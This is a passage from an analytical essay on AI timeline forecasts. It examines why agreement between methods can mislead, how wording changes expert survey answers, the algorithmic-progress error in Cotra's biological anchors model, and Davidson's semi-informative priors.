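Schupbach, in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* (2018), argues that independence is the wrong thing to look for. His leading example is Brownian motion, the constant jiggling of tiny particles in a fluid. The botanist Robert Brown first noticed it in 1827 in the pollen of one plant. He then saw it in other pollens, which ruled out the peculiar shape of the first pollen as the cause. He also saw it in inorganic material, including a fragment of the Sphinx, which ruled out a vital force in living matter. Physicists concluded decades later that the motion came from within the fluid.

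These experiments were far from independent. They used much the same equipment and procedure, so a fault in one would probably have affected the others. They were convincing because each ruled out an explanation that the previous ones had not. Schupbach therefore proposes that a further method helps if it would probably have agreed if the favored explanation were true and disagreed if the rival were true.

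Suppose several methods agree on a date around 2050. A reader gives a 40% chance that they agree because the date is about right, a 40% chance that they agree because of an error in a shared input, and a 20% chance that they agree for some other reason. Another method then gives the same date. Assume it had a 90% chance of doing so if the date is about right and a 30% chance if the earlier methods agree for some other reason.

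| Chance that the new method agrees if a shared error explains the earlier agreement | Probability that the date is about right, after it agrees |
|---|---|
| 10% (it does not use the shared input) | 78% |
| 90% (it uses the shared input) | 46% |

The new method is equally likely in both cases to give 2050 if 2050 is right, but the cases differ in how easily it could have exposed the error. Schupbach shows that the gain from eliminating a rival explanation also depends on how plausible the rival was and how well it had fitted the evidence, so ruling out an explanation that nobody believed adds little.

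A method can help rule out one explanation for the agreement but not another. For example, a forecast based on economic history might be a good check for an error in chip-price data. But if its author had read all the other forecasts, it is a poor check for whether forecasters adjust toward published dates. A compute-based model finished before those dates appeared would be a better one.

Both halves of the test also matter when a method disagrees. Davidson's prior uses so little information about AI that it would probably have given a late date even if the survey and biological anchors were right. Its late dates are therefore weaker evidence that those two methods share an error than the size of the gap suggests.

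Winsberg (2021), in *What does robustness teach us in climate science*, considers this explanatory approach the best available account of varied evidence in that field, and applies it to agreement among climate models. Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, argues that it has limits when the methods are models. One difficulty is that a model only returns what its assumptions imply, whereas Brown's particles could have stayed still, and that observation would have settled the question. Replacing one of a model's assumptions can show that the result didn't depend on it, but can't show that the remaining assumptions are true. Timeline methods that take in new data, such as measured benchmark trends, are somewhat closer to experiments, although getting from the data to a date still requires a model.

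### When dates are suspiciously close

Very close agreement can also be a sign that results are not independent. A poll of 1,000 randomly chosen voters has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points when a candidate has half the vote, so ten such polls taken in the same week should scatter by a point or two in each direction. If all ten fall within one point of each other, chance is a poor explanation. It is more likely that pollsters adjusted or withheld results that looked out of line, which is known as herding.

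The same reasoning applies to dates. If five forecasts have independent errors with a standard deviation of 10 years, the chance that all five fall within five years of one another is about one in 300. If the errors have a correlation of 0.6, part of the error shifts all the dates together, and the chance rises to about one in 50. Very tight clustering is therefore a sign that the errors are related.

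Some disagreement can therefore make a majority more credible. In the earlier example, ten methods had an even chance of sharing a single source, and unanimity gave a 75% probability that their answer was right. If eight of them answer "by 2050" and two do not, the probability that the eight are right is over 99%, because ten methods repeating one source would all have given the same answer. Real dependence is seldom so complete, and eight forecasts could easily have copied one another while two others disagreed, so the 99% is not a realistic estimate.

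The clustering test is much weaker for AI timelines than for polls. A poll's sample size determines roughly how much scatter to expect, but nobody knows the typical error of a transformative AI forecast. Dates within five years of one another are suspiciously close if that error is 10 years, but not if it is two.

Agreement can also look more surprising than it is when the forecasts are picked because they agree. In Epoch AI's 2023 review, the medians from Metaculus, Cotra and Samotsvety fell within four years of each other. If errors were independent and typically 10 years, three forecasts chosen in advance would be that close about 4% of the time. But these were the closest three of five judgments, and the chance that *some* three of five would be that close is roughly 30%, so the cluster alone is very weak evidence of herding.

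Forecasters can also agree without copying each other. Each pollster draws a separate sample of voters, but AI forecasters read the same benchmark results, chip prices and company announcements, and competent people who read the same evidence should reach similar conclusions. In Broomell and Budescu's model, judges combine a set of cues, giving each cue some weight and adding some random error. Two judges with no random error agree perfectly if they use the same cues and weights. If two such judges rely on entirely different cues, their judgments are still as correlated as the cues. For example, one forecaster might watch only chip spending and another only benchmark scores, but spending and scores have risen together.

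Agreement that comes from shared public evidence suggests that a date is a reasonable reading of that evidence rather than one person's eccentricity. This is useful to somebody who hasn't studied the evidence, but much less useful to somebody who has, and it gives no protection if the evidence is misleading. Herding is worse, because forecasters who move toward one another's answers also stop contributing what they alone know. In an information cascade, a few early answers can determine all the later ones. We can't distinguish herding from shared evidence by the dates alone. We also need records of what each forecaster believed before seeing the others' answers, or at least of who had read whom.

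## How much do expert survey answers depend on the wording?

The researcher survey and the biological anchors model agree for only one of the survey's two ways of asking about human-level AI. The 2023 survey's date was 2047 for machines that can do every *task* and 2116 for machines that can do every *occupation*. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the two dates ought to be close.

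Sarma and colleagues still relied on the 2023 figures in April 2026. Katja Grace, who leads the survey series, ran another round in 2024, and in October 2025 AI Impacts described the results as "coming soon." *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported on a newer survey of AI researchers, but led with the policy finding that more than half favored slowing or stopping frontier AI development.

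### How the organizers get from emails to a date

The organizers invite people who have recently published at leading AI venues. In 2022 they wrote to a random half of the authors from two conferences, and 738 people (17%) replied. In 2023 they wrote to every author they could find from six venues, and 2,778 replied. They offered $50 and described the subject only as "the future of AI progress," so that people with strong views on AI risk would have no special reason to take part.

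Grace and colleagues also looked up several hundred people who had not replied. Industry researchers, highly cited authors and people in Asia had been less likely to respond. Respondents who had studied in Asia as undergraduates expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) about 11 years sooner than other respondents, so more replies from this group would probably have made the survey's forecast slightly earlier. The organizers found no sign of a large bias. But only 7.6% of respondents had given "a great deal" of thought to when HLMI would arrive, and people who have not thought much about a question are more easily swayed by its wording.

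The organizers fit each respondent's three points with a gamma distribution, a smooth curve that starts at zero today and can have a long tail. Averaging these curves into one forecast hides a lot of disagreement. Among people who named a year for a 50% chance of HLMI, the median answer was 20 years away, but about one in seven said 7 years or less and about one in seven said 50 years or more.

Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, checked how much these calculations matter. A gamma distribution has only two adjustable numbers, so it usually can't pass through all three of a respondent's points. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Replacing the gamma distributions with curves that match every answer exactly hardly changed the combined result, so the curve-fitting is not the main problem.

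### Tasks and occupations

The survey randomly assigned each respondent either the question about tasks or the one about occupations. Usable answers came from 1,714 people on tasks and 774 on occupations. Because assignment was random, the two groups should have held similar views about AI, so the 69-year gap between their answers must come from the questions. A gap has also appeared in every round of the survey.

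| Round | 50% chance, every task | 50% chance, every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

A larger sample doesn't reduce any error caused by a question's wording, because everyone who answers reads the same wording. The narrow confidence interval that Grace and colleagues put around their 2023 curve reflects only the number of people who answered.

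The answers may differ because the two questions don't mean the same thing. In an earlier version of their paper, Grace and colleagues listed several ways respondents might have read them differently. Only the tasks question told people to assume that science continues without major disruption. People who got the occupations question first considered four specific jobs and then tried to name one of the last jobs that machines would take over, which may have made them think harder about obstacles. They may also have thought more about physical work, or predicted when employers would adopt AI, although the instructions told them to consider only feasibility. 80,000 Hours suggests that respondents may have pictured people keeping a few jobs, such as the priesthood, or may not have thought carefully.

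The 2023 question about HLMI covered every task, but Sarma and colleagues define HLMI by the older survey's lower bar of *most* human professions. This makes the gap look easier to explain than it is, because a much later date for *all* occupations would be no surprise under their definition.

Other answers in the survey count against some of these explanations. When respondents named a job that would be among the last to be automated, the most common category was computing and mathematics, followed by the sciences, so physical work was probably not the main obstacle they had in mind. A few jobs that are hard to automate can't explain the gap either, because respondents gave later dates for some single occupations than others gave for every task. According to 80,000 Hours, the median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI could do an AI researcher's job by 2033 and 10% by 2043. Respondents asked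 about every task gave medians of 10% and 30% for the same years. These answers cannot both be right, because "every task" includes an AI researcher's tasks. Differences in meaning probably account for part of the 69-year gap, but Grace and colleagues say they do not know what causes it.

### Are the early years more stable?

A government planning for the next decade needs the probability of early arrival and might not care whether the median is 2047 or 2116. At first sight, the wording affects this probability much less than it affects the median. Respondents collectively gave a 10% chance by 2027 when asked about tasks and by 2037 when asked about occupations, a gap of only ten years.

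However, the gap at 10% is small mainly because both dates are near, and the proportional effect is almost the same as at 50%. Measured from 2023, the wait for a 10% chance is 4 years under one wording and 14 years under the other, or 3.5 times as long. For a 50% chance, the waits are 24 and 93 years, or 3.9 times as long. The unprocessed answers, which Adamczewski tabulated, show an even larger effect at the early end.

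| 2023 answers | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability within 10 years | 18% | 6% |
| Average probability within 20 years | 35% | 12% |
| Median number of years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Median number of years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Median number of years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |

The median respondent's wait for a 10% chance is eight times as long with the occupations wording, while the wait for a 90% chance is twice as long. So the early part of the forecast also depends on the wording. The wording may still matter less for decisions based on that early part. A 6% chance and an 18% chance of full automation within ten years might both be high enough to justify the same preparations, whereas a planner who relied on the median would treat 2047 and 2116 very differently.

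### Asking for a year or a probability

A second random assignment varied only the answer format. Half of the respondents got three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and gave the number of years until the chance of arrival reached each one. The other half got time spans, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and gave the probability of arrival within each. Each respondent kept the same format throughout the survey.

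People asked to give years for set probabilities put a 50% chance of HLMI at 17 years, or 2040, while people asked to give probabilities for set years put it at 34 years, or 2057. This gap is much smaller than the one between tasks and occupations, but it is harder to justify because both groups were forecasting the same event under the same definition.

The effect also appears with nearer, more concrete milestones, such as machines being able to do a retail salesperson's job. When asked about the year 2043, the median respondent put the chance of this at 50%. When respondents named the year for a 50% chance themselves, only about 15% chose 2043 or later. The published estimate of 2047 gives the two formats equal weight because the organizers don't know which is more accurate.

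The answers are still useful even though they depend on wording. Between 2022 and 2023, the expected wait until machines could do every task fell from 38 years to 24, and the wait for every occupation fell from 142 years to 93. Researchers seem to have really changed their minds, because both waits fell by roughly 35% even though the two questions produced very different dates. The changes from 2016 to 2022 were less consistent. The tasks date moved one year earlier and the occupations date moved 26 years later, although the 2016 figure for occupations came from only 97 responses. Comparing rounds that used identical wording is still a better use of the survey than taking a year from a single answer.

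A third approach gives some support to the tasks date. The organizers asked respondents how long they had worked in their area of AI and how much of the distance to human-level performance the area had covered in that time. Extending each answer in a straight line gives a median of 19 years until the respondent's area reaches human level, which is fairly close to the 24 years from the tasks question and far from 93. Most respondents thought progress had sped up during their careers, so a straight line probably gives dates that are too late. But nobody knows how many areas must reach human level before machines can do every task, and Grace and colleagues treat the result as very rough.

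In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace lists inconsistent answers across framings as one of the survey's most serious limitations. She still defends publishing the answers, because governments have to act on some guess about the future and the guesses of thousands of informed people are often better than unstated ones.

### A share of votes reported as a probability

Wording can also mislead the people who report a survey. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute gave its LEAP panel descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI outcompetes any human software engineer and compresses years of research into days or weeks. Panelists estimated what percentage of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario best matched what had happened. The average expert expected 23% of the panel to choose rapid progress and 28% to choose slow.

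When the institute announced the results in November 2025, it said experts saw a 23% *chance* of rapid progress. Readers objected that a share of votes is not a probability. For example, someone who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may be 90% sure the candidate will win.

Two panelists could have answered 23% for different reasons. One might be certain that progress will be moderate but that 23% of the panel will call it rapid. Another might see a 23% chance of progress so fast that the whole panel calls it rapid, and a 77% chance that nobody does. The second panelist's answer equals the probability of the rapid scenario, but the first panelist thinks that scenario has almost no chance of being the panel's choice. The institute had collected only the shares, so nobody could recover the probabilities.

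By early December the institute had corrected its report and announcement to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. An automated summary posted under the announcement had already repeated the figure as a probability. One of the report's authors defended the question itself, saying that using the panel's later verdict lets the institute reward accurate answers where no objective test exists.

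Readers also complained that even the slow scenario involved a lot of progress. In it, AI could do about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours, and the survey offered no slower option. The author replied that "best matching" covers worlds with less progress than the slow scenario describes, and agreed that the reported results should include that phrase.

LEAP's 2026 question about AGI, which produced the experts' 2050 date, avoids the main problem because the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the probability that most panelists will agree, rather than the share who will. The panel's opinion still decides the outcome.

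### What can a matching date show?

The biological anchors model had a median of 2052. How well the 2023 survey matches it depends on which version of the survey result is used.

| Survey result | 50% chance by | Compared with biological anchors |
|---|---|---|
| Every task, respondents supplied years | 2040 | 12 years earlier |
| Every task, both formats combined | 2047 | 5 years earlier |
| Every task, respondents supplied probabilities | 2057 | 5 years later |
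| Tasks and occupations pooled by Adamczewski | 2073 | 21 years later |
| Every occupation | 2116 | 64 years later |

Adamczewski pooled the two questions because he thought publishing them separately left room for selective interpretation. His date of 2073 also reflects a different way of averaging, which he adopted with very low confidence, so it is no more authoritative than the others. Matches are easy to find in the table, since any model with a median between 2035 and 2062 would fall within five years of one of the three results for tasks.

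The organizers had settled on the survey's questions by 2016, four years before the biological anchors model existed, so they didn't choose them to produce the match. They also give the tasks and occupations results equal prominence. But Adamczewski found evidence that other people have reported the tasks result far more widely than the occupations result, and Grace and colleagues note that only the tasks result resembles other judgment-based forecasts. If people repeat the tasks date partly because it looks reasonable beside other dates, some of the agreement comes from that selection. There are also reasons to prefer the tasks result that don't depend on the agreement. More than twice as many people answered the tasks question, and 80,000 Hours argues that it is more relevant to when AI could start to speed up research.

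The value of the match depends on whether that preference is justified. Suppose a model's date has a typical error of 10 years. If neither wording deserves more trust, the best guess at what researchers believe is midway between 2047 and 2116, about 35 years from each. Adding an independent survey date with a 35-year error would reduce the model's error only from 10 years to about 9.6. If the tasks wording is the right one, the remaining uncertainty about format is about 8.5 years either way, and adding the survey would reduce the error to about 6.5 years. That gain would be useful, but it is an upper limit because it assumes that the researchers have no other source of error and share none with the model.

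The 69-year gap from rewording one survey question is also three times as large as the disagreement between forecasters. The 2026 forecasts compared earlier, including this survey's tasks date, had medians from 2027 to 2050, a range of 23 years.

With the occupations wording, the survey's median falls after 2100, as do the medians of Davidson's prior and the other outside-view models. The match is partial, because the occupations answers give about a 20% chance by 2051, while those models give 8% to 11% by 2050. But someone comparing only medians could cite the survey in support of either biological anchors or the models that differ most from the biological anchors forecast, depending on the wording.

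## How did the biological anchors model arrive at the 2050s?

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) reached a median of 2052 by estimating how many FLOP a developer would need to train a transformative AI with 2020 algorithms, then projecting when somebody could afford that much computation. That may not be the year the AI arrives. Cotra thought the model probably overstated the chance of arrival within a few years, because data or regulation could delay developers. She thought it understated the chance in the long run, when somebody might have found another way to build the AI. She rounded her own median to 2050.

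### Six answers to one question

For the first estimate, Cotra used six ways of counting the computation that "trained" the human brain, which give very different totals. She called them anchors. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Forecasting TAI with biological anchors”* gives their medians and weights.

| Anchor | What it assumes | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | As much computation as a brain performs from birth to age 32 | 10<sup>28</sup> | 5% |
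| Brain-sized network, short horizon | Feedback within about 17 minutes | 10<sup>32</sup> | 15% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10<sup>33</sup> | 10% |
| Brain-sized network, medium horizon | Feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10<sup>34</sup> | 30% |
| Brain-sized network, long horizon | Feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10<sup>37</sup> | 20% |
| Evolution | All computation by nervous systems since the first neurons | 10<sup>41</sup> | 10% |

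The remaining 10% covers the possibility that every anchor is far too low.

A brain performing about 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP a second would perform about 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in 32 years. Cotra set her median for the lifetime anchor well above that, partly because machines are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts. A very low requirement would also have meant that AI systems that already existed had a good chance of being transformative, and they plainly were not. For the evolution anchor, she assumed about 10<sup>21</sup> ancestors alive at any time, each with the processing power of a nematode worm.

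The three brain-sized networks carry 65% of the weight. For these, Cotra used a formula:

training FLOP = F × H × KP<sup>α</sup>

F is the computation the model performs in a "subjective second," the time it takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. Cotra set it at about 10<sup>16</sup>, ten times her estimate for the brain, to allow for cruder designs. P is the number of parameters (the adjustable values in the network), which she put at about 3 × 10<sup>14</sup>. KP<sup>α</sup> is the number of training examples needed, and a worked example in her report uses K = 1,700 and α = 0.8. H, the effective horizon length, is how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse.

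With these central values, the network needs about 6.5 × 10<sup>14</sup> examples. Training takes about 6.5 × 10<sup>30</sup> FLOP if each example lasts one subjective second, about 2 × 10<sup>34</sup> if each lasts an hour, and about 2 × 10<sup>38</sup> if each lasts a year.

Cotra found every horizon from one second to several years plausible and called this her biggest source of uncertainty. A network that handles customer service calls can get useful feedback within minutes. But she thought a transformative model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person. Natural selection probably shaped that ability over generations lasting months or years, so training might need horizons of similar length. On the other hand, human overseers can reward behavior that pays off much later, as parents do with tooth-brushing. OpenAI's system for the video game Dota learned to win 20-minute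 games with a horizon of about two minutes. (This horizon is not the same quantity as METR's time horizon.)

### When could somebody afford it?

Cotra assumed that the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion in 2025 and that spending would then double every two years. She capped spending at 1% of the largest economy's GDP, using megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project as a guide. She also assumed that the price of computation would halve about every 2.5 years and level off once it had fallen by a factor of a million. Better algorithms would halve the FLOP required every two to three and a half years, depending on the anchor, up to a total reduction of between 100-fold and 100,000-fold.

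These forecasts give the size of the largest training run that somebody could afford in each year. The model's probability for that year is the share of the requirement distribution that falls below that size. This probability is 8% by 2030 and reaches 50% in 2052.

The spread of dates comes from uncertainty about the requirement, because the model used fixed values for the rates of progress. According to Astral Codex Ten, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, argued that fixing these rates made the model overconfident. The largest error turned out to be in one of those fixed values.

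### The error in algorithmic progress

In 2023 Davidson published a model that extends Cotra's by letting AI speed up its own development. Crox (2025), in *Takeoff speeds update*, compared Davidson's inputs with Epoch AI's later measurements. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, extended the comparison to Cotra's model. By his account, the two models predicted that effective compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew about 10.7-fold. Their forecasts of spending and hardware prices were fairly close, but they predicted that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, and the measured gain was about 200%, or a tripling.

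Cotra warned that she had "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and had spent less time on this input than on any other main component. Her chief source was a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown on image recognition. They retrained six networks dating from 2012 to 2019 until each matched AlexNet, the leading network of 2012. The 2019 network needed 44 times fewer FLOP than AlexNet, so the requirement halved about every 16 months. The only other systematic study Cotra knew of was a 2013 review by Katja Grace, who now leads the researcher survey, and Cotra relied on a colleague's summary of it.

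A halving every 16 months is a gain of about 70% a year. Cotra chose a slower rate because image recognition is a narrow problem with a clear benchmark, so researchers can work on it directly, which they can't do for a transformative task. The adjustment was reasonable, but the rate should have been adjusted upward. Later research found that measured progress can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks, and matching AlexNet was an easy task. In proportional terms, about two-thirds of the shortfall came from the paper's figure and one-third from Cotra's adjustment.

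GPT-3, the most advanced model of 2020, took about 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP to train, and the middle of Cotra's requirement distribution was around 10<sup>35</sup>, a gap of twelve factors of ten. The number of years needed to close that gap is 12 divided by the base-10 logarithm of the yearly growth factor.

| Yearly growth in effective compute | Years to close the gap | Year, starting from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
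| 3.6-fold | 22 | 2042 |
| 10.7-fold | 12 | 2032 |

The first row gives a date a decade before the model's actual median. One reason is that spending growth and price improvements slow down in the full model. Another may be that the 3.6-fold growth rate is wrong. Alexander also gives 3.6 as the measured growth in physical compute alone, so one of the two figures could be a mistake. Crox gives about 2.5-fold a year for Davidson's original settings and about 12-fold for the measured rate. Closing the gap would take 30 years at the first rate, which leads to 2050, and 11 years at the second.

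The second row also needs a qualification, because closing the gap in 12 years requires a roughly 370,000-fold gain from algorithms, and Cotra capped that gain at 1,000-fold for the medium-horizon network. If the cap stays and physical compute keeps growing 3.6-fold a year, the gap closes after about 16 years, in 2036.

The tripling is uncertain. In *On the origins of algorithmic progress in AI*, the research lab MIT FutureTech reports that some innovations help large models far more than small ones, so the measured rate depends heavily on which older algorithm serves as the baseline. *Selection bias in observational estimates of algorithmic progress* shows that Epoch AI's method could err in either direction, depending on whether developers with better algorithms tend to use more or less computation. But even if algorithms only doubled in efficiency each year, the gap would close in about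 14 years, and a date in the 2050s requires a much larger error in the tripling estimate.

### Why the anchors mattered less

Removing the strangest anchors hardly changes the model's answer, although many critics attacked the anchors and the evolution anchor was easy to criticize. When the anchors are ordered by size, the median of the weight falls on the medium-horizon network, with or without the lifetime and evolution anchors. Astral Codex Ten likewise notes that the full model's estimates barely change if only the most plausible anchor is kept.

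A wrong growth rate has no such counterweight, because it stretches the wait for every anchor.

| Anchor | Years from 2020 at 3.6-fold growth | Years from 2020 at 10.7-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 9 | 5 |
| Short horizon | 16 | 9 |
| Genome | 18 | 10 |
| Medium horizon | 21 | 11 |
| Long horizon | 25 | 14 |
| Evolution | 32 | 17 |

A tenfold error in the requirement moves the date by less than two years at the slower rate and by about one year at the faster rate. This is easy to miss in the report, which devotes far more argument to the brain than to algorithms. The blogger Nostalgebraist came close to noticing it at the time. He argued that the whole model depended on continued hardware improvement, and added almost in passing that the forecast of algorithmic progress looked weak.

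The requirement still matters because, although errors in individual anchors tend to cancel, an error that moves the middle of the distribution by several orders of magnitude does not. The separate effects of Crox's two changes to Davidson's model show this.

| Change to Davidson's model | Date of full economic automation |
|---|---|
| None | 2040 |
| Faster growth in compute and algorithms | late 2034 |
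| Lower training requirement | 2032 |
| Both | late 2028 |

The lower requirement comes from Crox's estimate that AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research and development. He extrapolated from there to full automation, which cut the requirement from 10<sup>36</sup> to 2 × 10<sup>32</sup> FLOP. He calls this the more debatable of the two changes. He also expects growth in physical compute to slow because of cost, and settles on about 2030 after considering several scenarios. Alexander says that plugging in Epoch AI's numbers gives the 2030 date, but according to Crox, those numbers account for only about half of the shift.

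### What the match with the survey concealed

In Epoch AI's review, the model's date was 2052, seven years before the researcher survey's 2059. Nobody had asked the researchers to use Cotra's growth rates, so the survey looked like an outside check on her result. But the match depended on a growth rate that turned out to be wrong. Correcting that rate alone moves Davidson's version of the model to 2034, about 25 years before that survey's date and 13 years before the next survey's date of 2047.

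The survey may still prove right, since its date doesn't depend on Cotra's arithmetic and the corrected model could be wrong about the compute requirement. But the agreement didn't reveal the error, and it probably made people less likely to look for one. The two methods could have matched by chance. Or the surveyed researchers, like Cotra, might have expected algorithms to improve slowly, in which case both dates were late for the same reason. The survey answers can't show which explanation is right, because each respondent gave only a single year. Some critics suspect instead that the expected date influenced the choice of inputs.

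A measurement of one input exposed the problem. Inputs can be checked this way long before transformative AI arrives, and doing so tests a model more directly than making another forecast of the final date. One strength of Cotra's method is that she stated her inputs clearly enough for other people to find the faulty one.

### The superforecasters' inputs

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Some of its questions resembled inputs to Cotra's model. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* put the superforecasters' median answers into the model and kept Cotra's training requirements. Only 31 or 32 superforecasters answered each of these questions.

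| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion by 2025 | $35 million by 2024 |
| Time for that spending to double | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Time for the price of computation to halve | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Time for algorithms to halve the FLOP required | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |

With the superforecasters' inputs, the model gives a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2050, compared with about 46% with Cotra's. The median moves to around 2090, though *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) puts it at around 2080. The model's probabilities of 35% by 2070 and 60% by 2100 fit 2090 better. The biggest cause of the delay was the superforecasters' forecast of slower growth in spending.

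The superforecasters did worse than Cotra on spending. *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model?* also described her $1 billion figure as too high. According to Crox, Epoch AI later estimated that training OpenAI's GPT-4.5 cost about $400 million. Cotra's figure was 2.5 times that amount, while the superforecasters' was one-eleventh of it. Their figure was already too low by 2023, even though they made their forecast two years after hers and for an earlier date. Their forecast for algorithms was closer than Cotra's to Epoch AI's estimate at the time, a halving every nine months. But their question concerned only image recognition, so they may not have expected such fast progress in AI generally.

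The tournament's organizers also asked superforecasters about advanced AI directly, both during the tournament and in a survey afterward.

| Superforecasters' answers | By 2050 | By 2070 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their inputs in Cotra's model | 20% | 35% | 60% |
| The philosopher Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists | 21% | not asked | 75% |
| AGI: cheap AI can fully replace human labor, or has a comparable effect | not asked | 13% | not asked |
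| Transformative AI: world output grows by more than 15% in a year | not asked | 3.75% | 3% |

The 78 superforecasters who answered the later survey outnumbered those who supplied the inputs. Their answers were not entirely consistent, since they gave growth above 15% a smaller chance by 2100 (3%) than by 2070. Even so, the gap between 35% and 13% is too wide to dismiss as noise. Hadshar points out that the superforecasters would probably have rejected some of the model's assumptions, including its training requirements. A forecaster can expect the computation to become affordable and still doubt that it will produce AGI.

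Someone looking for agreement could also cite the Bostrom question and the model, which give almost the same probability for 2050. Hadshar cautions that both define their targets differently from the later survey, so firm conclusions are hard to draw. For 2070, the model's probability is nearly three times what superforecasters gave when asked directly about AGI, and more than nine times what they gave for transformative AI.

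## What do priors based on past research efforts say?

The superforecasters' 13% chance of AGI by 2070 is close to Davidson's prior, which gives 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100. His method uses almost no information about AI, leaving out benchmark results, expert opinion and, with one exception, comparisons with the brain. Errors in that kind of evidence therefore had little chance to affect his dates, so agreement between his prior and the other methods would have been unusually valuable.

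### From failed trials to a probability

Davidson started from a rule that Pierre-Simon Laplace devised to estimate how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, given only how many times it has risen before. The rule assumes that every trial has the same unknown chance of success, and that every value of that chance is equally plausible at first. After n failures and no successes, the next trial has a 1/(n + 2) chance of succeeding. If each year of AI research since 1956 is a trial, 64 trials had failed by the end of 2020, so the chance of AGI in 2021 was 1 in 66, and the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 was about 20%.

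Davidson considers this far too optimistic. The rule gives a 50% chance that AI research would succeed in its first year and a 91% chance that it would succeed within ten, but ambitious research projects rarely succeed so quickly. The result also depends on an arbitrary choice of trial length. Using months instead of years raises the ten-year figure to 99%.

He therefore replaced Laplace's 1/2 with a first-trial probability, f, based on experience with other technologies. After n failures, the chance of at least one success in the next m trials is then

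m / (1/f + n + m − 1).

With f = 1/300, 64 failures and 16 more trials, this is 16/379, or about 4%. Setting f to 1/2 gives 16/81, or about 20%, the same as Laplace's rule.

| f | Chance of AGI within 50 years, judged in 1956 | Chance by 2036, after 64 failures | Median year, after 64 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 98% | 20% | 2085 |
| 1/50 | 51% | 12% | 2133 |
| 1/100 | 34% | 9% | 2183 |
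| 1/300 | 14% | 4% | 2383 |
| 1/1000 | 5% | 1.5% | 3083 |

When f is small, the failures hardly matter. With f = 1/300, the chance of success in 16 years would be 5.1% with no failures, and it is 4.2% after 64. The low result therefore comes almost entirely from the choice of f. Davidson concludes that a probability of AGI by 2036 much below 5% needs some other justification, such as a belief in 1956 that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years.

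The failures change the forecast much more for an optimist, who starts with a high f. By the formula, the median wait from 2020 is 1/f + 63 years, so no value of f gives a median before the mid-2080s. Davidson also tried a setting that lowers the estimate faster after each failure, which would make the median even later.

### Where the 1 in 300 comes from

Davidson chose f by looking at four groups of comparable cases.

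| Comparable cases | What they suggest for f | How informative Davidson finds them |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technologies that a scientific field is trying to build | Above 1/3000; estimates of 1/300 and 1/50 | Most |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat |
| High-impact technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, or below 1/300 on stricter assumptions | Weakly |
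| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least |

For the first group he listed 11 successful efforts, which took a median of 75 years. He adjusted for the list's omission of fields that failed and used f = 1/300 as a conservative estimate, which implies a 25% chance of success in the first century of work. The third group is a check against setting f too high, because a large f applied to every ambitious project under way in 2020 would predict an implausible number of transformative technologies each decade.

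The best data are for mathematical conjectures, which Davidson thinks have the least in common with AGI. He calls all four arguments fairly weak and accepts that a reasonable person could choose an f three times higher or lower. That choice alone can put the 2036 figure anywhere from about 1.6% to 9%. He suggests testing the method on technologies that people in 1920 expected to be important, but leaves this for future research.

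A reader commenting on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* raised a more basic objection, that it makes no sense to speak of a "first trial" with a definite probability. The trials are unrealistic, since AI research builds on earlier work and AGI was never going to arrive in 1957. Davidson tested how much this matters by requiring success at several independent tasks, while keeping a 25% chance of success in the first century. The chance of AGI by 2036 rises from 4.2% to 5.4% with two tasks and to 6.9% with a hundred, so the unrealistic trials don't explain why the result is low.

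### Counting researchers and computation

Treating each calendar year as one trial gives 1960 the same weight as 2020, although far more people now work on AI. Davidson therefore tried defining a trial as a 1% increase in the total research effort so far. He set the probabilities so that a field growing by 4.3% a year, the average for US research since 1930, would get the same results as when each calendar year was a trial. AI research has grown by about 11% a year, so each of its years counts as about 2.5 years in that field. The 64 failures become about 159, the next 16 trials become about 40, and the chance by 2036 rises to 40/498, or 8%.

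He also tried defining a trial as a 1% increase in the computation used for the largest training run. To convert computation into research effort, Davidson counted about five doublings of computation as one doubling of research effort, based on the image-recognition study that Cotra used for algorithmic progress. He also used Cotra's draft forecasts of prices and spending. The chance by 2036 is then 7% if the largest run costs $100 million in that year and 13% if it costs $100 billion. GPT-4.5 cost about $400 million, which is already more than the $100 million in the lower estimate.

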